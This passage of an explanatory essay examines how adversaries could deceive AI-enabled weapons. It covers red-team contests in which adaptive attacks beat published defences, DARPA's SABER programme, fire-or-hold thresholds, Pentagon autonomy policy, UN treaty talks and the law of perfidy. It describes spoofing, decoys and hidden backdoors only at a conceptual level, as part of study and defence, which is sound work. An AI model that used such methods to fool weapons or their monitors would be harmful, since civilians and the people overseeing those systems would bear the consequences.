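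The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. People found successful attacks in every scenario they tried, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Nasr and colleagues note that defences for image classifiers had failed in the same way for a decade. Designers published defences with good results, and others then broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Defences against poisoning and backdoors later followed the same pattern.

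The researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power and often many attempts with feedback, which an enemy would have only if he had stolen a copy of the weapon's software, so these success rates don't predict how often an enemy would deceive a weapon. The study is better evidence of how reliable the tests are than of how easily weapons can be deceived, since a defence that stops 99 per cent of old attacks may stop hardly any new ones.

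DARPA's newer programme, SABER, tries to close the gap between laboratory and battlefield. It is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, to test AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors and can combine hacking with physical objects. It will get different amounts of information about the systems, so the trials should show how well secrecy protects them.

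DARPA's *SABER* page gives the programme's aims but no results. It states that attacks known from research have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". SABER's manager, US Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers hadn't fully explored how an enemy could combine attacks to cause real harm. The public evidence therefore doesn't support a confident claim that these weapons are either safe from deception or easy to deceive.

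A useful test result would state how much the attacker knew and how much effort they made, along with the score. A classifier might be right 95 per cent of the time normally, 80 per cent against a red team that had never seen it, and 40 per cent against one that had a copy for a month. A commander could then judge which red team most resembles the enemy. This assessment would be out of date whenever the developers changed the model or the enemy learned something new.

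### When is it worth firing?

How much trust a weapon needs depends on what happens when it is wrong. Let p be the probability that a target is real. Firing makes sense when

p × harm from sparing a real target > (1 − p) × harm from firing at a false one

If losing a ship is 999 times worse than wasting a burst of ammunition on a decoy, the ship should fire at anything with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being a missile. If the object might be an airliner instead of a decoy, and losing the airliner is as bad as losing the ship, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

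Deception undermines this calculation because the enemy can raise p to make the weapon fire or lower p to prevent it from firing. A safe fallback is therefore an action whose harm stays tolerable whether or not the target is real. Whether such an action exists varies greatly between close-in missile defence, a drone that has lost its radio link, an AI-recommended strike list and nuclear warning.

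| Use | Time to decide | Harm from a false target | Harm from not firing at a real one | Chance of an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in missile defence | Seconds to a minute or two | Wasted ammunition, or a friendly or civilian aircraft lost | The ship is hit | Very small |
| Drone that has lost its link | Usually under a minute | A few deaths, perhaps of civilians | One drone wasted | None outside the drone |
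| AI-recommended strike list | Hours or days for buildings, minutes for vehicles | Civilian deaths, perhaps at many sites | The target survives for now | Good, if staff have time |
| Nuclear warning | Minutes | Nuclear war by mistake | Missiles and bombers lost on the ground | Good, if separate sensors work |

### Seconds to decide

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it rises above the horizon. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile 5 metres above the waves, that happens at a distance of roughly

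4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 28 km

At 300 metres per second the missile arrives about 93 seconds later, and a missile three times as fast arrives in 31. The crew have no time to investigate, so it is not safe to hold fire until someone confirms the target. If the system stopped firing whenever it detected signs of deception, an enemy could also easily exploit this by creating those signs and then sending real missiles.

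The safer course is to keep firing, but within limits the crew set beforehand. The gun might engage only objects that are low, fast and on course to hit the ship, in a sector that friendly aircraft have orders to avoid. It will still fire at a decoy that meets all these conditions. The short-range Phalanx gun on many American ships carries only about 20 seconds' worth of ammunition, so a few good decoys could empty it. Broad criteria are worse, as the Patriot shootdowns over Iraq and Kuwait showed.

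The ship can also release chaff, clouds of metal strips that distract a missile's radar. Chaff is a good fallback because it does little harm if the missile turns out not to be real, although it can confuse friendly weapons. During an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the automatic gun of the frigate USS *Jarrett* reportedly fired at chaff from the battleship USS *Missouri*, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*.

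A drone that has lost its link is a different case, because it is cheap and the operator can send another. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last kilometre. Some drones can then use their own cameras to follow a target that the operator selected earlier. At 30 metres per second, the drone covers that kilometre in 33 seconds, and nobody can correct it during that time.

If a drone loses sight of its target behind trees and picks up the nearest similar vehicle on the other side, it has in effect selected a new target, which may be an ambulance or a farmer's truck. The safe fallback is to disarm and come down somewhere empty if the match to the original target becomes doubtful, or if the drone exceeds the area or time limit its operator set. Flying home is riskier because a drone that relies on satellite navigation may follow false signals to the wrong place, as Iran claims to have made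 an American drone do in 2011.

If a drone aborts its mission when its software is uncertain about its inputs, an enemy can gain something just by creating that uncertainty. The gain is small for one drone, but if 1,000 drones with the same software all aborted during an assault, the troops who depended on them might suffer heavy losses. Commanders should therefore have another weapon ready, such as artillery, that doesn't depend on the same software.

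### Hours for a strike list, minutes for a nuclear warning

For most targets on a strike list, delay does little harm. A headquarters building will be in the same place tomorrow, so the safe fallback is to hold the strike until someone confirms the target with recent evidence from outside the system. The Pentagon is investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, Iran, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Public reports about outdated geographical data in that case don't suggest enemy deception, but checking a recent photograph could catch outdated data as well as falsified data.

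The volume of targets makes them difficult to check. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 2 per cent are false. Ten officers who spend 20 minutes on each target need 33 hours to check them all. If they check a random sample of 50 instead, they have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false target, but on average they find only one of the 20. If they find one, they know the list is unsafe but not which other targets to remove. An enemy could exploit this by adding plausible false targets to the list, so that the staff either skip the checks or fall behind.

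Waiting can also help the enemy if the target is a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. A drone that keeps watching the launcher gives the commander time to verify the target. If no drone is available, the commander has to choose between letting the launcher go and risking the lives of whoever is really there.

Nuclear warning has the least room for error and, in principle, one of the best checks. The United States looks for missile launches with infrared satellites and for missiles in flight with ground radars, which work by different physical means. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system, and screens at NORAD showed a large, coherent, but false Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that they had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes. This was an accidental version of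 the Matrix scenario. The officers could catch the error because the false data had entered after the sensors, and they could bypass the computers to check with the sensor sites.

A check like this can fail if an enemy disables one kind of sensor or if a missile arrives before the radars can detect it. Waiting for more evidence is then safe only if enough weapons would survive an attack. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate after the first explosions, so an enemy gains much less by tricking it into waiting. But if a country has only a few missiles in known places, it may lose them all, so making them harder to destroy would do more to reduce the danger of false warnings than improving the warning software.

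### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and substantially revised in 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people, including some officers, believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who said so in 2021 and adds that he was "simply wrong". The directive sets out when a weapon needs an extra review by senior officials but, as Lawfare explains, neither bans nor permits any particular weapon.

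Two of the directive's provisions bear on deception. Testers have to check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, which is close to what Nasr and colleagues recommend for language models. People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI rules. Intervention helps when somebody can see the malfunction, but a deceived weapon may appear to be working perfectly as it flies towards the wrong target.

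Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden missile attacks are exempt from the review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of it in cases of "urgent military need". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Members of Congress have drafted a provision, recorded in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, that would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers.

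The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year. Public accounts don't establish whether the new version has appeared. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the 2023 text lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The text also applies to weapons, which leaves the status of decision-support software unclear. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This makes sense for deception, because false data in such software can misdirect every weapon that uses its target list.

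The January 2026 AI strategy of the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, puts much more weight on speed. It states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow new systems, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not fixed by law. New commercial models are supposed to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

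Fast updates would hinder a deceiver, whose stolen copy of a model might be out of date within weeks. They would also leave a red team less than a month to attack each model before soldiers started using it. The Department of War plans to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Neither measure would reveal a backdoor whose trigger had not yet appeared.

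Although some official policy favours speed, the White House memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, and for a test range if Congress funds it. How much this testing helps will depend largely on whether the methods include attackers who adapt, and whether anyone can waive them.

Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. New targeting guidance, approved in April without public announcement, says that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The guidance warns that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary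 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to build and provide autonomous systems.

### What other states have agreed

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want.

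Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and that delegates chose the word "develop" after some objected to "negotiate". Campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

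The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Even with an ordinary autonomous weapon, the person who activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Deception makes "unpredictable" hard to define, because a simple weapon might be highly predictable on a test range but quite unpredictable near an enemy who can send it false signals. The experts would have to decide which of these two settings to judge a weapon by.

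No treaty requires human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but some nuclear-armed states have promised it. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep humans in control of and involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

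The 2022 pledge covers the information behind the decision, while the Biden–Xi formula covers only the decision itself. A president could therefore keep the Biden–Xi promise by deciding personally, even if software had assembled the entire picture and the picture was false. The 2022 pledge is broader, but it requires only that people be involved, and they might all be looking at the same false information.

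The American position has also become less clear. Guidance issued under President Biden barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The June memorandum cancels Biden's main order on national-security AI, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes that rule. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex. Under a defence act from December 2024, it is still US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

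### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits most of the deception that armies use. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. Ruses were lawful before the treaty, and states that have not joined it may also use them. False radar echoes and inflatable tanks are normally lawful ruses.

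Article 37 of the Protocol, however, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that he is protected under the law of war, or must protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy. The rule exists because troops who have seen such a trick may start shooting people who really are surrendering.

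The landing ship with a freighter's identity is a harder case. Naval custom has long allowed warships to sail under false colours if they show their true ones before attacking. The San Remo Manual, an influential 1994 statement by experts of the law of naval war, accepts this but forbids warships ever to pose as hospital ships, ships on humanitarian missions or passenger ships carrying civilians. Ordinary freighters are not on that list. The ship could therefore probably cross the strait lawfully disguised as one, but its crew would have to drop the disguise before opening fire.

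The drafters of the 1977 rules did not have to consider whether deceiving an enemy's software counts as winning the confidence of an "adversary". An altered picture has made software label a tank an ambulance. If a tank crew used the same trick in combat to get close and kill, one could argue that they had won an adversary's confidence, because the enemy force relies on its software and would afterwards have reason to distrust real ambulances. A defence lawyer could reply that no person ever believed the tank was protected and that criminal rules should be read narrowly. No court has settled the point.

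Other rules fill part of this gap. Misusing the red cross, or the radio and electronic signals that the Protocol provides for medical units, is unlawful whether or not anyone dies as a result. Forces that use deception also have to take constant care to spare civilians. False navigation signals aimed at drones may be a lawful ruse, but a force could still break the law by sending them across a crowded shipping lane, knowing that tankers may collide.

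### Who answers when the weapon hits civilians?

An enemy who takes over a drone and steers it into a market has attacked civilians, and it makes no legal difference who built or launched the drone. Responsibility is less clear when the enemy only supplies false information and the other side decides to fire. A force that surrounds a school with convincing decoy launchers has probably failed in its duty to protect civilians under its control, and may have committed a crime if it wanted the school to be hit.

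The attacking side must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong. Courts judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who took proper care and was honestly deceived has generally committed no crime, since war crimes usually require intent or knowledge. An officer who knew that a classifier was easy to fool and had hours to check its list, but didn't, would find it harder to use the deception as an excuse.

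Testing therefore has legal consequences. Once a red team has shown that a certain trick makes a weapon attack the wrong vehicles, the weapon's users can no longer call that error unforeseeable. This should encourage commanders to demand safeguards, but it could also tempt organisations to leave systems untested.

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation. But if everyone on the firing side acted reasonably and nobody can identify the deceiver, the victims may have no one to sue. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that built the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system, but American courts dismissed the case because the shooting was part of combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

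The White House memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, under a heading about censorship, bias and surveillance. It does not specify who is accountable when an enemy misleads a weapon.

Any system of accountability would need evidence of what the weapon received. If a missile hits a hospital, the government that fired it has a strong motive to blame enemy spoofing, and the enemy has an equally strong motive to deny it. Investigators could test such a claim only if the weapon or its control station had recorded the raw sensor data, the software version and the time of each decision in a form that neither side could alter. A small drone that explodes on impact destroys any record it carries, and it can't transmit a copy beforehand if jamming has cut its link.
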